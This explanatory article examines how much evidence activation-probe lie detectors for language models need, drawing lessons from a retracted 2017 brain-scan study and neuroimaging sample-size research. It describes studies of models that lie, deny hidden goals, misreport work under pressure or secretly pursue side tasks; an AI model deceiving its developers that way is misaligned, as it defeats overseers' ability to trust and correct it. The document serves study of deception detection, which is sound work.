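# How many prompts and models are needed before a classifier of a model's internal states can support claims about honesty?

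## What does a classifier of internal states measure, and what is it used to claim?

A probe is a small classifier trained on a neural network's internal activity to predict some property of the text the network is processing. A probe serves as a lie detector when it predicts whether an answer from a large language model, the kind of system behind chat assistants, is a lie. A lie here is a statement the model makes while believing it to be false. Deception also requires an intent to mislead.

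AI safety researchers are interested in such detectors because a capable model might mislead its developers without leaving any sign in its written answers. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that a detector with any signal would help in safety tests, in deployed systems or during training, but that researchers can evaluate one only with examples they can confidently label as honest or deceptive. Published detectors often score very well. In 2024, for instance, researchers at Anthropic reported probes that predicted almost perfectly when a deliberately corrupted model was about to misbehave.

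Such an accuracy figure may come from a few hundred prompts and a single model, so it may not hold for other prompts or models. A 2017 brain imaging study is a cautionary example. It compared 17 people with 17 others, reported 91 percent accuracy, and was retracted in 2023.

### How researchers build a probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes on the way are its activations. Most probes read them from the residual stream, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, describe as a shared channel to which every layer adds. In symbols,

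h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ),

where h(ℓ) is the residual stream after layer ℓ, a(ℓ) is the output of the attention component, which moves information between tokens, and m(ℓ) is the output of a component that transforms each token's numbers separately. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta on which much of this research relies, has 80 layers and produces 8,192 such numbers per token at each of them.

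A linear probe turns one of these lists of numbers into a single score with a weighted sum, s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far an answer lies along it. This method assumes that the model represents the property as a direction. Barez and colleagues find good support for that assumption with some concepts, but also a fair number of counterexamples.

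Yoo and Skapars (2026) describe a typical method in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They took answers that another model had labelled honest or deceptive and ran each through the subject model, which is the model whose answers the probe is to classify. They used a small one, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They recorded the activations at layer 15, averaged them over the tokens of the answer, and fitted the weights by logistic regression. Logistic regression converts the score s into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and adjusts the weights until the probability is as close as possible to 1 for lies and to 0 for honest answers. A cruder method, which requires no fitting, subtracts the average activations for the honest answers from the average for the lies and uses the difference as the weights.

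Probes differ in the answers they are trained on. Many learn from instruction pairs, in which the same statement appears once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to deceive. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026) describes this as a shift of focus from the lie itself to the intent to lie. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) instead ask the model after its answer whether it has just lied, and train a probe on the activations at its yes or no. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compared eight earlier linear probes, which differed most in the composition of their training data. Developers had presented some of these as deception probes, but the probes had, in effect, learned from labels for lie detection.

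### A toy example

Suppose a model had only two activations per answer. Four honest answers give the points (1, 1), (2, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 2), and four lies give (3, 2), (4, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 3). The honest answers average (1.5, 1.5) and the lies (3.5, 2.5). Using the difference, (2, 1), as weights gives an answer (x, y) the score 2x + y. Honest answers then score between 3 and 6 and lies between 8 and 11, so a threshold of 7, halfway between the two average scores, separates them without error.

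That is no achievement, since the weights came from these same eight points. With thousands of activations and fewer examples than activations, many directions will separate almost any training set. The test is on held-out answers, which had no part in the fitting:

| Held-out answer | Activations | Score | Flagged at threshold 7 | Flagged at threshold 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (0, 2) | 2 | no | no |
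| Honest | (2, 0) | 4 | no | no |
| Honest | (1, 3) | 5 | no | no |
| Honest | (4, 0) | 8 | yes | no |
| Lie | (1, 4) | 6 | no | no |
| Lie | (4, 1) | 9 | yes | no |
| Lie | (3, 4) | 10 | yes | no |
| Lie | (5, 2) | 12 | yes | no |

At a threshold of 7, the probe flags three of the four lies, a true positive rate of 0.75, and one of the four honest answers, a false positive rate of 0.25. Accuracy is the share of all answers classified correctly, here six of eight, or 0.75. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged. It is also 0.75 here, but the two measures can differ widely when lies are rare. On a set with one lie in a hundred answers, a classifier that flagged nothing would have an accuracy of 99 percent but a balanced accuracy of 0.5, the same as chance.

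AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. The table gives 16 pairs of one lie and one honest answer. The lie scores higher in every pair except the one where the lie scores 6 and the honest answer scores 8, so the AUROC is 15/16, or about 0.94.

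### High AUROC, useless threshold

In the last column of the table, the threshold is 13 and the classifier flags nothing, so its true positive rate is zero and its balanced accuracy is 0.5. The AUROC is still 0.94 because it depends only on the order of the scores, which the threshold does not change.

Thresholds do end up above every score in a test set, because researchers commonly set them on other data. They usually run the probe on ordinary answers to ordinary instructions and choose the threshold that flags 1 percent of them. If the test answers all score lower than the ordinary ones, the threshold sits above them all. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) tested a probe on answers in which Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct denied knowing something hazardous that it had been shown to know. The AUROC was 0.936, but at the threshold the probe flagged none of the 139 lies.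 The set also held 2,000 honest answers, so a detector that never flagged anything would have been 93.5 percent accurate.

Moving the threshold does not always help. If five of 100 honest answers score above all of 100 lies and the other 95 score below all of them, the AUROC is 0.95. But any threshold that flags at most one honest answer must be higher than four of those top five scores, so it catches no lies. Al Zami and colleagues also tried thresholds that flagged 1 percent of each dataset's own honest answers, which avoids the problem of using a threshold set on other data. The same probe then caught 32 percent of the lies, and the best of their six detectors caught less than half on each of four models.

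Strict cut-offs matter because honest answers usually far outnumber lies. With 10 lies among 10,000 answers, a probe that catches 73 percent of lies and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest answers raises about 107 alarms, of which seven are correct. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) advises that where monitoring is costly, the share of lies caught at a 1 percent false positive rate can matter more than AUROC. Researchers who want to know how a model represents lies have reason to prefer AUROC. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) explicitly does so and leaves strict thresholds to future work. An AUROC figure misleads readers who take it for the performance of a working detector.

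The share of lies a probe catches can also depend on how its threshold is computed. Cooney and colleagues re-implemented a 2025 probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, which had caught 96 percent of lies in a role-playing dataset at a nominal 1 percent false positive rate. The probe judges an answer by its average score over tokens, but the released code set the threshold using individual token scores pooled across all the ordinary answers. With the threshold recomputed from the averages, the probe caught 73.2 percent of lies.

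### Cross-validation and matched samples

Holding out answers for testing leaves fewer for training, which is a problem when data are scarce. Cross-validation addresses this by dividing the dataset into, say, five parts, training on four and testing on the fifth, and repeating until each part has been the test set once. The reported figure is the average of the five test results. In each round, the test part must not influence any part of training, including the choice of layer and the averages used to rescale the activations. Such influence is called leakage, and it makes the result unreliable.

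Cross-validation only estimates performance on more data of the same kind. Yoo and Skapars trained a probe on role-playing scenarios and tested it on three other deception datasets, where its AUROC was 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606. Probes trained and cross-validated within those datasets reached between 0.869 and 0.950. So the activations held the information in every case, but the probe trained on role-playing data had learned a direction that did not transfer.

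A probe can separate honest from lying examples using any consistent difference between them, and lying may be the least conspicuous one. In the denied-knowledge set, 125 of the 139 lies were denials of knowledge, compared with only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. A rule that uses only the text and flags every denial gets an AUROC of 0.916. Al Zami and colleagues also scored 1,000 random directions on the same answers, and one in forty reached 0.926 or higher. These results make the probe's AUROC of 0.936 look like weaker evidence of lie detection.

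The remedy is to use matched samples, which are pairs or groups of examples that differ only in the property of interest. Al Zami and colleagues restricted the test to replies consisting of one identical sentence, "I do not know the answer", which was a lie in 78 cases and honest in 112. The probe's AUROC dropped to 0.779, slightly above the 0.733 that random directions reached on the same replies. This match is incomplete because the lies and the honest denials answer different questions. Cooney and colleagues use each trivia question twice, once with a prompt that encourages honesty and once with a prompt that encourages lying, and keep only questions that the model answers correctly without either prompt. Because the prompts differ, a probe may detect the instruction to lie rather than the lie. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) contains 477 office and household tasks in which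 something puts the model under pressure to misreport its work. Each is paired with a version of the same task without the pressure, so the two versions still differ in pressure.

No match removes every difference, and even with a perfect one, a probe would show only that information about the label can be recovered from the activations. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, recall a problem that neuroscientists call "decoding from the retina": a powerful enough classifier could recognise objects from the activity of the retina, but nobody would conclude that the retina recognises objects. This limit may not matter for a detector, which requires the information to be present but does not require anyone to understand what the model does with it. Barez and colleagues make this point about the Anthropic probes, which used no examples of the dangerous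 behaviour, only the contrast between a "yes" and a "no" to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. But a detector that works for unknown reasons can be trusted only under the conditions in which it was tested, so it is important to say which conditions a claim covers.

### Four claims of rising strength

Reports on probes often mix claims that need very different evidence. It helps to distinguish these claims by the population each one generalises to, because a study has to sample that population.

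| Claim | Population | What a study must sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The probe separates the examples in this test set. | The test set itself | Nothing further |
| 2. It detects this kind of lie in this model. | All prompts on which this model might tell this kind of lie, and comparable prompts that it answers honestly | Prompts |
| 3. It detects lies of many kinds in many models. | Kinds of lie, and models | Kinds of lie and models, with prompts for each |
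| 4. Its output shows whether a particular model is honest about itself, for instance about a hidden goal. | Models that have the goal and deny it, and models that truthfully deny it | Models of both sorts |

Claim 1 is a description, so it is true if the labels are correct and there is no leakage. Every figure quoted so far supports at least this claim. Claim 2 is the first that needs statistics, because the test prompts represent prompts that nobody has written yet. Researchers can mostly support it with effort alone. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained lie probes for four language models on between 100 and 3,000 question-and-answer pairs per model in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, which compares what auditors of AI systems need.

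For claim 3, "the probe" no longer means one set of weights, because those fit the activations of a single model. If anything generalises across models, it is the recipe for training a probe. Cooney and colleagues train a new probe for every model they test, even for modified copies of the same one, and their recipes gave a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) tests claim 3 with the broadest data, 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of material, balanced by label and controlled for length. Probes trained on this collection detected an AI agent secretly pursuing a second task in simulated work environments with an AUROC of 0.987, slightly better than language models that read the agent's actions. Al Zami and colleagues used a different recipe, which transferred between datasets better than ordinary probes on three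 models but worse on a fourth, Qwen2.5-72B, so tests on the first three alone would have appeared to support the general claim.

Claim 4 differs in kind because each model supplies only one label, however many prompts it receives. If a model is asked a thousand times, in different wordings, whether it has a hidden goal, and it always says no, then all the answers are lies if it has the goal and knows it, and otherwise none are. Nobody can estimate an error rate from that single label. Goyal and colleagues had the same problem in a simpler task, estimating how unequally a classifier treats two groups of people. Each classifier has only one such gap, so they had to train 1,650 classifiers to have examples to learn from.

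For hidden goals, the equivalent is a supply of model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw. Hollinsworth and colleagues used two that gave the same denial of the same goal. The denial was true for one model and a lie for the other, and a probe distinguished their answers with an AUROC of 0.995. It caught 94 percent of the lies with 3 percent false positives. This is strong evidence that the probe detects more than the wording, but it comes from only two models.

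Cooney and colleagues tested detectors on 13 model organisms of seven types, built on two closely related base models, and had less success. The method of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.75 and, at its threshold, a balanced accuracy of 0.52. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope for lie detectors, as one auditing tool among several, from a strong hope, that a detector could support statements such as "model M does not believe it has goal G, with probability ≥ 95%". The strong hope is claim 4 with a stated probability. The weak hope requires less, since a detector that responds to general misbehaviour may still show an auditor where to look.

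### A scan of a person and the activations of a model

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave probes their name in machine learning and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a network. Ivanova and colleagues trace the method back to brain-imaging studies of the early 2000s. They define a probe, in both fields, as a supervised model that maps a system's activity in response to a set of stimuli to features defined independently of the system. Neuroscientists call this a decoding model, and *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) lists truthful behaviour among the things one might decode. The activity is a pattern of blood-oxygen signals across small volumes of tissue in a brain scan, and a vector of activations in a language model. The person being scanned corresponds to the model, and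 the trials in the scanner correspond to the prompts.

Scanner time is expensive and the signal is noisy, so each person contributes few trials, but a laboratory with money can recruit more people. A language model, by contrast, can process a hundred thousand prompts, and researchers can record its activations exactly. Claim 2 is therefore far easier to support for a model than for a person. Independent models are harder to obtain than additional people, because few organisations can afford to train one, and those that do release families of related models. Cooney and colleagues tested prompted lying on 31 models, an unusually large number for this research, but 11 of them belong to a single family, Qwen.

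## Why did the brain-scan study of 17 against 17 fail?

Suicidal patients often hide their intent. A widely quoted figure is that nearly 80 percent of patients who die by suicide deny suicidal thoughts the last time they see a mental health professional, but it comes from a study of psychiatric inpatients, who may not represent everyone at risk. In 2017 Marcel Just, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, and six colleagues proposed a marker that does not rely on what patients say. They trained a classifier on brain scans of young adults and reported that it distinguished those with suicidal thoughts from healthy controls with 91 percent accuracy.

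### Thirty-four people and thirty words

Just's team enrolled 79 people, 38 with current suicidal thoughts ("ideators") and 41 controls. Each person lay in a scanner and thought about 30 words as they appeared on a screen. Ten words related to suicide, such as "death" and "overdose", ten were positive and ten were negative. Each word appeared six times, for three seconds each time, so each person completed 180 trials but supplied only one label, ideator or control. A model also supplies only one label in a test for hidden goals.

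The main analysis used 17 ideators and 17 controls. The team kept only people whose scans allowed a separate classifier to identify which word they were thinking about, with a score of at least 0.6. Twenty-one ideators failed this check. The team attributed failures to wandering attention and head movement. Twenty controls passed, and the team randomly dropped three to make the groups equal.

For each of these 34 people, the classifier received 30 numbers, the average activity in each of five brain regions during each of six words. The team chose the words "death", "cruelty", "trouble", "carefree", "good" and "praise" by searching through all 30 words in the study. The classifier was a simple type called Gaussian naive Bayes. For each group, it estimates the average of each number and how widely people vary around that average. It then computes which group would be more likely to produce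 a new person's numbers, treating the numbers as independent of one another.

The team tested the classifier with leave-one-out cross-validation. They trained it on 33 people, classified the remaining one, and repeated this for all 34. The classifier got 15 of the 17 ideators and 16 of the 17 controls right. Coin-toss guessing would do at least that well about four times in ten million. But even at face value, 31 out of 34 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 75 percent to nearly 100 percent.

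Three other results seemed to support this one. A second classifier separated nine ideators who had attempted suicide from eight who had not, with 94 percent accuracy (one error in 17). The team also tested the main classifier more harshly, by training it on nine people from each group and testing it on the other eight from each. Accuracy averaged 76 percent over 1,000 random splits, which the team took as evidence that the classifier generalised. The smaller training set could explain the 15-point drop, because a classifier trained on 18 people should do worse than one trained on 33. The team also applied the original classifier to the 21 ideators it had excluded and reported 87 percent accuracy.

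### Exclusions and settings

In 2019 Simon Eickhoff, who directs a neuroscience institute in Düsseldorf, called the paper "extremely poor science" on Twitter, according to Retraction Watch's *High-profile paper that used AI to identify suicide risk from brain scans*. In 2021 he and three colleagues published a formal critique in *Nature Human Behaviour*, the journal that had published the paper.

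They objected first that the main analysis left out 45 of the 79 people enrolled, with an unknown effect on the result. The test on the 21 excluded ideators does not answer this objection, because the team compared them with the same 17 controls as before and left out the 24 excluded controls. Nearly half of the supposedly new sample had therefore already been in the main analysis. The classifier flagged 17 of the 21 ideators, but it might have flagged just as many controls with poor scans, in which case it was responding to scan quality.

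Eickhoff and his colleagues then shuffled the labels "ideator" and "control" 800 times and reran the published analysis each time. The 95 percent interval for accuracy was about 20 percentage points wide. As they noted, this shows how unstable results from so few people are. But an interval that wide around 50 percent ends near 60 percent, so this instability alone cannot explain an accuracy of 91 percent.

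Their third finding came closer to the cause. They identified six settings in the analysis:

- whether to leave out the occipital cortex, at the back of the brain
- the size above which to divide a cluster of voxels, the small units of volume in a scan
- how many people had to contribute to a voxel
- how many voxels a cluster needed
- how many voxels to start from
- whether to copy a cluster by hand for one control participant

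When each of the six settings was varied with the other five held fixed, the published value always gave the highest accuracy, and even small changes often lowered it substantially.

This looks as if someone had tried many values and kept the best, but Just's team had already denied doing so. In *Reply to 'Neural signatures to emotion-related word stimuli may vary'* (2018), a response to an earlier letter, Just and his six co-authors said they had fixed the classifier and its settings in advance, following previous studies. They also acknowledged picking the most discriminating words afterwards. Both statements are consistent with Eickhoff's finding. If the team chose its words and regions with the settings at their published values, those choices would suit those values, and other settings would tend to do worse even if nobody had tried them.

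### How the choice of words leaked the answers

Timothy Verstynen and Konrad Körding reran the analysis with the code and data that Just's team had made public. In *A critical reappraisal of predicting suicidal ideation using fMRI* (2021), they argue that the team chose the classifier's features, meaning the numbers it receives, using data from the same people it was then tested on. They call this "feature hacking".

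The search for words began with the single word that best separated the groups, then added whichever word helped most in combination with those already chosen, and stopped when another word lowered the accuracy. Stopping at six words out of 30 this way requires comparing 189 sets of words. A similar search reduced about 25 brain regions to five. Verstynen and Körding had to infer some of this because the team had not released all of its code, but they could see no way to produce one list of words and regions for all participants without using all participants' data.

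The leak is easy to overlook because each round of the final test does hold one person out. Suppose one of the ideators is called Anna.

1. The researchers test the word "death" on all 34 people by leave-one-out and count how many it classifies correctly. Anna's brain happens to respond to this word as other ideators' brains do, so she adds one to the count.
2. They test the other 29 words in the same way. Several of them misclassify Anna. "Death" has the highest count, partly thanks to her, and they keep it.
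3. They add further words that correct the remaining errors, and again Anna is among the people whose errors count.
4. For the final test they hold Anna out, train the classifier on the other 33 people and classify her correctly. The averages inside the classifier owe nothing to Anna, but the list of words does.
5. The same holds for each of the other 33 people, so no one in the final test is new.

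Suppose the scans held no information and each word classified people at random. One word would classify 17 of the 34 people correctly on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.9. The best of 30 such words would get about 23 right, or 68 percent, before the search combined any words.

To avoid the leak, the researchers would have to repeat the whole search for words in every round, using only the 33 people in training. Anna's data would then not affect the words used to classify her. But the list might differ from round to round, so the accuracy would be that of the search procedure rather than of one fixed list. That is a drawback for a team that wants to name the words that mark suicidal thinking. Verstynen and Körding also thought the sample was too small for an unbiased search.

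They instead removed the selection and measured the accuracy that remained. All five accuracies come from leave-one-out tests on the same 34 people, and the last column converts them into numbers of people.

| Words | Regions | Accuracy | Correct out of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original six | The original five | 91% | 31 |
| The original six | All | 65% | 22 |
| All 30 | The original five | 59% | 20 |
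| All 30 | All | 41% | 14 |
| Chosen by a new stepwise search | Chosen by a new stepwise search | 32% | 11 |

Removing either selection lowers the accuracy by 26 or 32 points, and removing both lowers it by 50, to 41 percent, which is no better than guessing. Verstynen and Körding regard the 41 percent as the only unbiased figure in the table, but it may understate what an unbiased classifier could do. Using every word and region gives the classifier some 750 numbers per person instead of 30, and if most of them are noise, they can hide a real signal. A search repeated inside each round might have done better. The 50-point drop therefore shows that the reported accuracy depended on one particular selection, but it isn't a reliable measure of the leak.

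The last row is weaker evidence. Verstynen and Körding ran their own stepwise search with logistic regression. It returned one word, "vitality", and two regions, only one of which was on the original list. This search also used all 34 people, so its result was open to the same leak, and it was poor anyway. The row is mainly evidence that the published description was not enough to recover the original selection.

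### Accuracies below chance

Two of the figures in the table are below 50 percent, the accuracy expected from guessing. A classifier with no useful information often scores below that level in a leave-one-out test with two equal groups.

One reason is that removing a person tips the balance of the rest. If the researchers hold out an ideator, 16 ideators and 17 controls remain. A classifier that finds nothing useful in the scans leans towards the commoner label, "control", and is wrong. If they hold out a control, it leans towards "ideator" and is wrong again. A rule that simply predicted the commoner label would misclassify all 34 people. In general, let N be the number of people, μ the share of ideators among them, and y the label of the person held out, 1 for an ideator and 0 for a control. The share of ideators in the training set is then

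(μN − y)/(N − 1),

which is lower by 1/(N − 1) when the person held out is an ideator. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, tested the effect on purely random data. Logistic regression, which should have had an AUROC of 0.5, averaged 0.23. Two other kinds of classifier came out at 0.48, so the size of the bias depends heavily on the method. Their remedy is to drop one randomly chosen person with the opposite label from each training set, which keeps the balance constant and brought logistic regression back to about 0.5.

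*Classification Based Hypothesis Testing in Neuroscience* (Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2016) describes a related effect on the group averages. Suppose ideators and controls both average exactly 0 on some measure of brain activity, and the classifier assigns each person to the group with the nearer average. If we hold out an ideator who scores 1.6, the other 16 ideators average −0.1 while the controls still average 0, so the classifier assigns this person to the controls. An ideator at −1.6 would leave an average of +0.1 and also be misclassified, as would any control. Every answer is wrong even though the groups do not differ. When the groups differ strongly, this shift in the average is too small to matter.

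Below-chance accuracy is therefore usually a sign of a weak signal or none, rather than a pattern that the classifier has learned backwards. The 41 percent hardly needs even this explanation, since 14 correct answers are only three fewer than guessing gives on average. Verstynen and Körding also warn that leave-one-out testing can inflate accuracy, but the bias that Austin and colleagues found lowers it, so that bias cannot have helped to produce the 91 percent.

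### Defence and retraction

Just and two co-authors, Cherkassky and Brent, answered Eickhoff's critique in *Reply to: Towards increasing the clinical applicability of machine learning biomarkers in psychiatry* (2021). According to Retraction Watch, they rejected the criticisms but conceded that the sample size was a limitation and pointed to a larger study in progress.

By then they had known of the suspected leak for about a year, since an email in April 2020. Verstynen and Körding submitted their critique to the journal that summer. In January 2023, after pressing the editor for a decision, they learned that the journal would publish it. Just's team had written a response to appear alongside the critique, but while revising it they confirmed that their method was flawed, and they retracted the paper instead. Just, Pan and colleagues' *Retraction Note* (2023) attributes the error to the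 stepwise method, which had fitted the features to that particular dataset and so overestimated how accurately the classifier could identify people with suicidal thoughts. All seven authors agreed to the retraction and announced that they would try again with new data. Carnegie Mellon's 2017 press release, Rea's *Brain Imaging Science Identifies Individuals With Suicidal Thoughts*, now carries a notice of the retraction.

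Eickhoff was unhappy with the retraction and told Retraction Watch that he would have preferred the article to stay online next to its critiques. He saw no fundamental difference between his own objections and those of Verstynen and Körding. His view has some merit, because the public code and data allowed others to find the fault, and a reader learns more from the paper and the critiques together than from a withdrawn claim. But the authors no longer stood by the main conclusion, and the paper had already been cited 134 times.

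### Was it the sample or the leak?

The larger study, Just, Mason and colleagues' *Neural Representations of Death-Related Concepts Identify Conceptual Alteration of Self*, came out in March 2026. Its grant summary, NIH's *Imaging the Suicide Mind using Neurosemantic Signatures as Markers of Suicidal Ideation* (2020), cited the 91 percent as a promising pilot result and described a plan for 300 ideators, 100 psychiatric patients who had never been suicidal and 100 healthy controls. According to Dolan's *How “mindreading” AI detects hidden suicidal thoughts* (2026), the study compared 89 ideators with 65 healthy controls, after the team had excluded 77 other participants, and the accuracy was between 57 and 61 percent.

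That is a small effect at best. The baseline is 58 percent if the figure is plain accuracy, because calling everyone an ideator would score that on this sample, and 50 percent if it is balanced accuracy. In the new study, only the words related to suicide separated the groups, while positive and negative words did no better than chance in 2026. Yet five of the six words selected in 2017 were positive or negative, and only "death" came from the suicide list. One would expect this if the earlier search had been picking up chance patterns in a sample of 34 people. The comparison is not exact, because the new analysis concentrated on brain regions associated with thinking about oneself.

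The leak therefore probably caused most of the gap between 91 percent and about 60 percent. A classifier with 60 percent accuracy would almost never get 31 of 34 people right by chance alone. The 2017 result did not accurately describe even its own test set, because the classifier was built partly from that test set. Repeating the search inside each round would have prevented the leak without adding participants.

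The small sample also left a wide margin of error around any result and made the leak's effect much larger. The best of 30 useless words reaches about 68 percent accuracy on 34 people, but the same search would reach only about 52 percent on 3,400 people, because chance differences between words shrink as the number of people grows.

The two groups also differed in depression, which a larger sample would not have fixed. The controls had no history of psychiatric disorder and averaged 0.5 on a standard depression questionnaire, while the ideators averaged 12.2. Even a classifier free of leakage might therefore have been detecting depression. Just's team adjusted for these differences statistically and obtained 94 percent, but that figure came from the same 34 people. The psychiatric patients planned for the larger study would have been a better check, but the comparison Dolan describes again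 used only healthy controls.

The shortage of people also helped to hide the leak. It made leave-one-out testing the natural choice, and holding out each person in turn looks strict. Among the people with clear scans, only three controls and no ideators were left for a final test. The accuracy also reassured the team. In a checklist published with the article, they had to explain how they had determined their sample size. They cited their earlier autism study, which also had 17 people in each group, and added that the 91 percent accuracy showed the sample was large enough.

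## What has brain imaging learned about sample size since?

In research that classifies people from brain scans, the smallest studies tend to report the highest accuracies, so a high accuracy is poor evidence that a sample was large enough. *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* (Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues, 2019) covers 55 studies that used machine learning to distinguish autistic from non-autistic people, mostly from brain images. The median study had 80 participants. Reported accuracy correlated at −0.70 with the logarithm of sample size, so sample size accounted for about half of the variation in accuracy.

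In 2018, 49 teams competed to distinguish people with depression from healthy controls, using anatomical brain scans of 2,240 people. On a large independent test set, they got between 60 and 65 percent right. Many smaller studies had reported 80 percent or more, though one would expect a classifier to improve with more data.

### A lucky test set

Flint, Cearns and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression*, used the competition's scans to simulate many laboratories that each recruit a few people. They treated 934 patients and 934 controls as the whole population. A classifier trained and tested on all of them was 61 percent accurate. They then drew 1,000 random samples at every size from 4 to 150 people, with equal numbers of patients and controls in each sample. On each sample they ran the field's usual analysis,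 which tests a linear classifier by leave-one-out cross-validation.

In samples of 20, accuracy ranged from 10 to 95 percent, and 13 percent of the samples reached 70 percent or more. In samples of 100, it ranged from 35 to 81 percent, and 2 percent of the samples reached 70 percent. A dummy classifier that guessed without using the scans showed the same pattern, so the spread was not caused by anything specific to depression or brains.

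In leave-one-out testing, a small sample means both a small training set and a small test set. Flint and colleagues separated the two by varying one and keeping the other large:

| What they varied | Accuracies at size 20 | Accuracies at size 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole sample, with leave-one-out | 10–95% | 35–81% |
| The training set, with 300 people to test on | 32–69% | 51–70% |
| The test set, with one classifier trained on 1,254 people | 35–95% | 51–79% |

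Small training sets produced some bad classifiers, but none that scored above 70 percent. On test sets of 20 people, a single fixed classifier scored anywhere from 35 to 95 percent, depending only on who was in the test set. Researchers can use a large test set to detect a classifier that had an unlucky training set, but they can't tell from within a study that the test set itself was lucky.

Flint and colleagues report that the chance of a score of 70 percent or more fell from 30 percent with a test set of 20 people to 13 percent with a test set of 100. Even 13 percent looks high, because a classifier with a true accuracy of 61 percent should score that well on 100 people only about 4 percent of the time. The likely reason is that all the test sets came from the same pool of 300 people, who were slightly easier to classify than the rest. The scores at size 100 centre on 65 percent rather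 than 61, so even a pool of 300 can give a result that is a few points off.

Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, had already estimated how far a cross-validated accuracy is likely to be from the true one, using simulations and real brain scans:

| Sample size | 30 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin of error, in percentage points | ±15 | ±10 | ±6 | ±3 |

About one estimate in 10 is off by more than the margin, with roughly half of those too high and half too low. If each prediction were independent and had a 75 percent chance of being correct, the margin for 100 people would be only 7 points. Real margins are wider because the classifier varies with its training data and because scans from the same person or session resemble one another. In a public competition to diagnose schizophrenia from scans, the organisers scored every entry on two test sets, of 30 and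 28 people. An entry's two scores often differed by about 15 points.

Researchers often estimate the uncertainty in a classifier's accuracy from how much the accuracy varies between cross-validation folds. This underestimates the uncertainty, because the training sets overlap heavily and the results are not independent. In Varoquaux's simulations, error margins calculated this way were at best 0.7 times as wide as they should have been.

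When the margin of error is wide, researchers can also raise their reported accuracy more by trying several analyses. Varoquaux took scans of one person looking at faces and places and swapped the labels in every other session, so that no classifier should have beaten 50 percent. Almost 50 standard variants of the analysis scored between 44 and 52 percent when run on all 12 sessions together, but the best variant reached 71 percent when run on only four.

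### How selective publication turns error into bias

Overestimates and underestimates cancel out if every laboratory publishes its result. Suppose a classifier has a true accuracy of 60 percent, and 100 laboratories each test it on their own sample. Suppose also that a laboratory publishes only if its result is significantly better than guessing, meaning that guessing would score that high less than 5 percent of the time.

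| People tested per laboratory | Correct answers needed | Laboratories that publish | Average published accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 13 | 78% |
| 100 | 59 | 62 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 527 | 100 | 60% |

No laboratory in this example did anything wrong. The 100 laboratories that each tested 20 people average 60 percent accuracy, but 87 of them publish nothing. Someone who read only the published papers would see accuracy fall from 78 to 60 percent as samples grew, and might conclude that the larger studies were careless or recruited unsuitable patients.

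Studies that measure the strength of an association have the same problem. In *Counteracting the overestimation of effect size in mass-univariate brain-wide association studies*, Goltermann, Winter and colleagues (2026) examined 3,401 scans for links between body mass index and grey matter density at different points in the brain. At the point with the strongest link, body mass index explained 3.6 percent of the variation in density. They also picked a point with no link and drew 500 random samples of 25 people. On average, body mass index appeared to explain 5.6 percent of the variation there, more than at the point with the strongest link in the full data. In the most extreme sample, it appeared to explain 43 percent.

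This average is too high even before anyone selects results for publication, because a share of explained variation cannot be negative, so chance correlations raise it whether they are positive or negative. The strongest true effect had a correlation of −0.19 in the full data, but in samples of 25 it ranged from −0.73 to +0.60, so even its direction was uncertain. When Goltermann and colleagues tested the associations from small samples on held-out people, most predicted worse than assuming no association.

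### Leakage that shrinks as samples grow

Leakage can also make accuracy fall as sample size grows. Vabalas and colleagues generated 50 random numbers for each imaginary person, assigned the people to two groups arbitrarily, then selected measurements that looked useful and trained a classifier on them. An unbiased test should give 50 percent accuracy on average. They compared five ways of testing at sample sizes from 20 to 1,000.

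The scheme they call K-fold cross-validation scored well above 50 percent in small samples and was still above 50 percent at 1,000. In their version, researchers choose the measurements and settings using all the data before starting the cross-validation. The name is misleading, because dividing the data into K parts is harmless in itself. Making those choices using all the data is the fault that led to the retraction of the study of 17 against 17.

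Two schemes stayed at about 50 percent at every sample size. One is a single split, in which the researchers set aside a test set before making any choices and use it only once. The other is nested cross-validation, in which every participant is in a test set in one of the rounds. In each round, the researchers make every choice again using only that round's training data, and they compare the options by running a second cross-validation within that data. Just's team would have had to choose its words again in each round.

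Vabalas and colleagues also tried nesting only one of the two steps, choosing measurements or tuning settings. When they chose measurements on all the data but tuned the settings inside each round, the scores were too high at every sample size. When they tuned on all the data but chose measurements inside each round, there was much less bias, and almost none with logistic regression. They kept only 10 of 50 measurements, and they warn that tuning could matter more in an analysis that relies less on selection.

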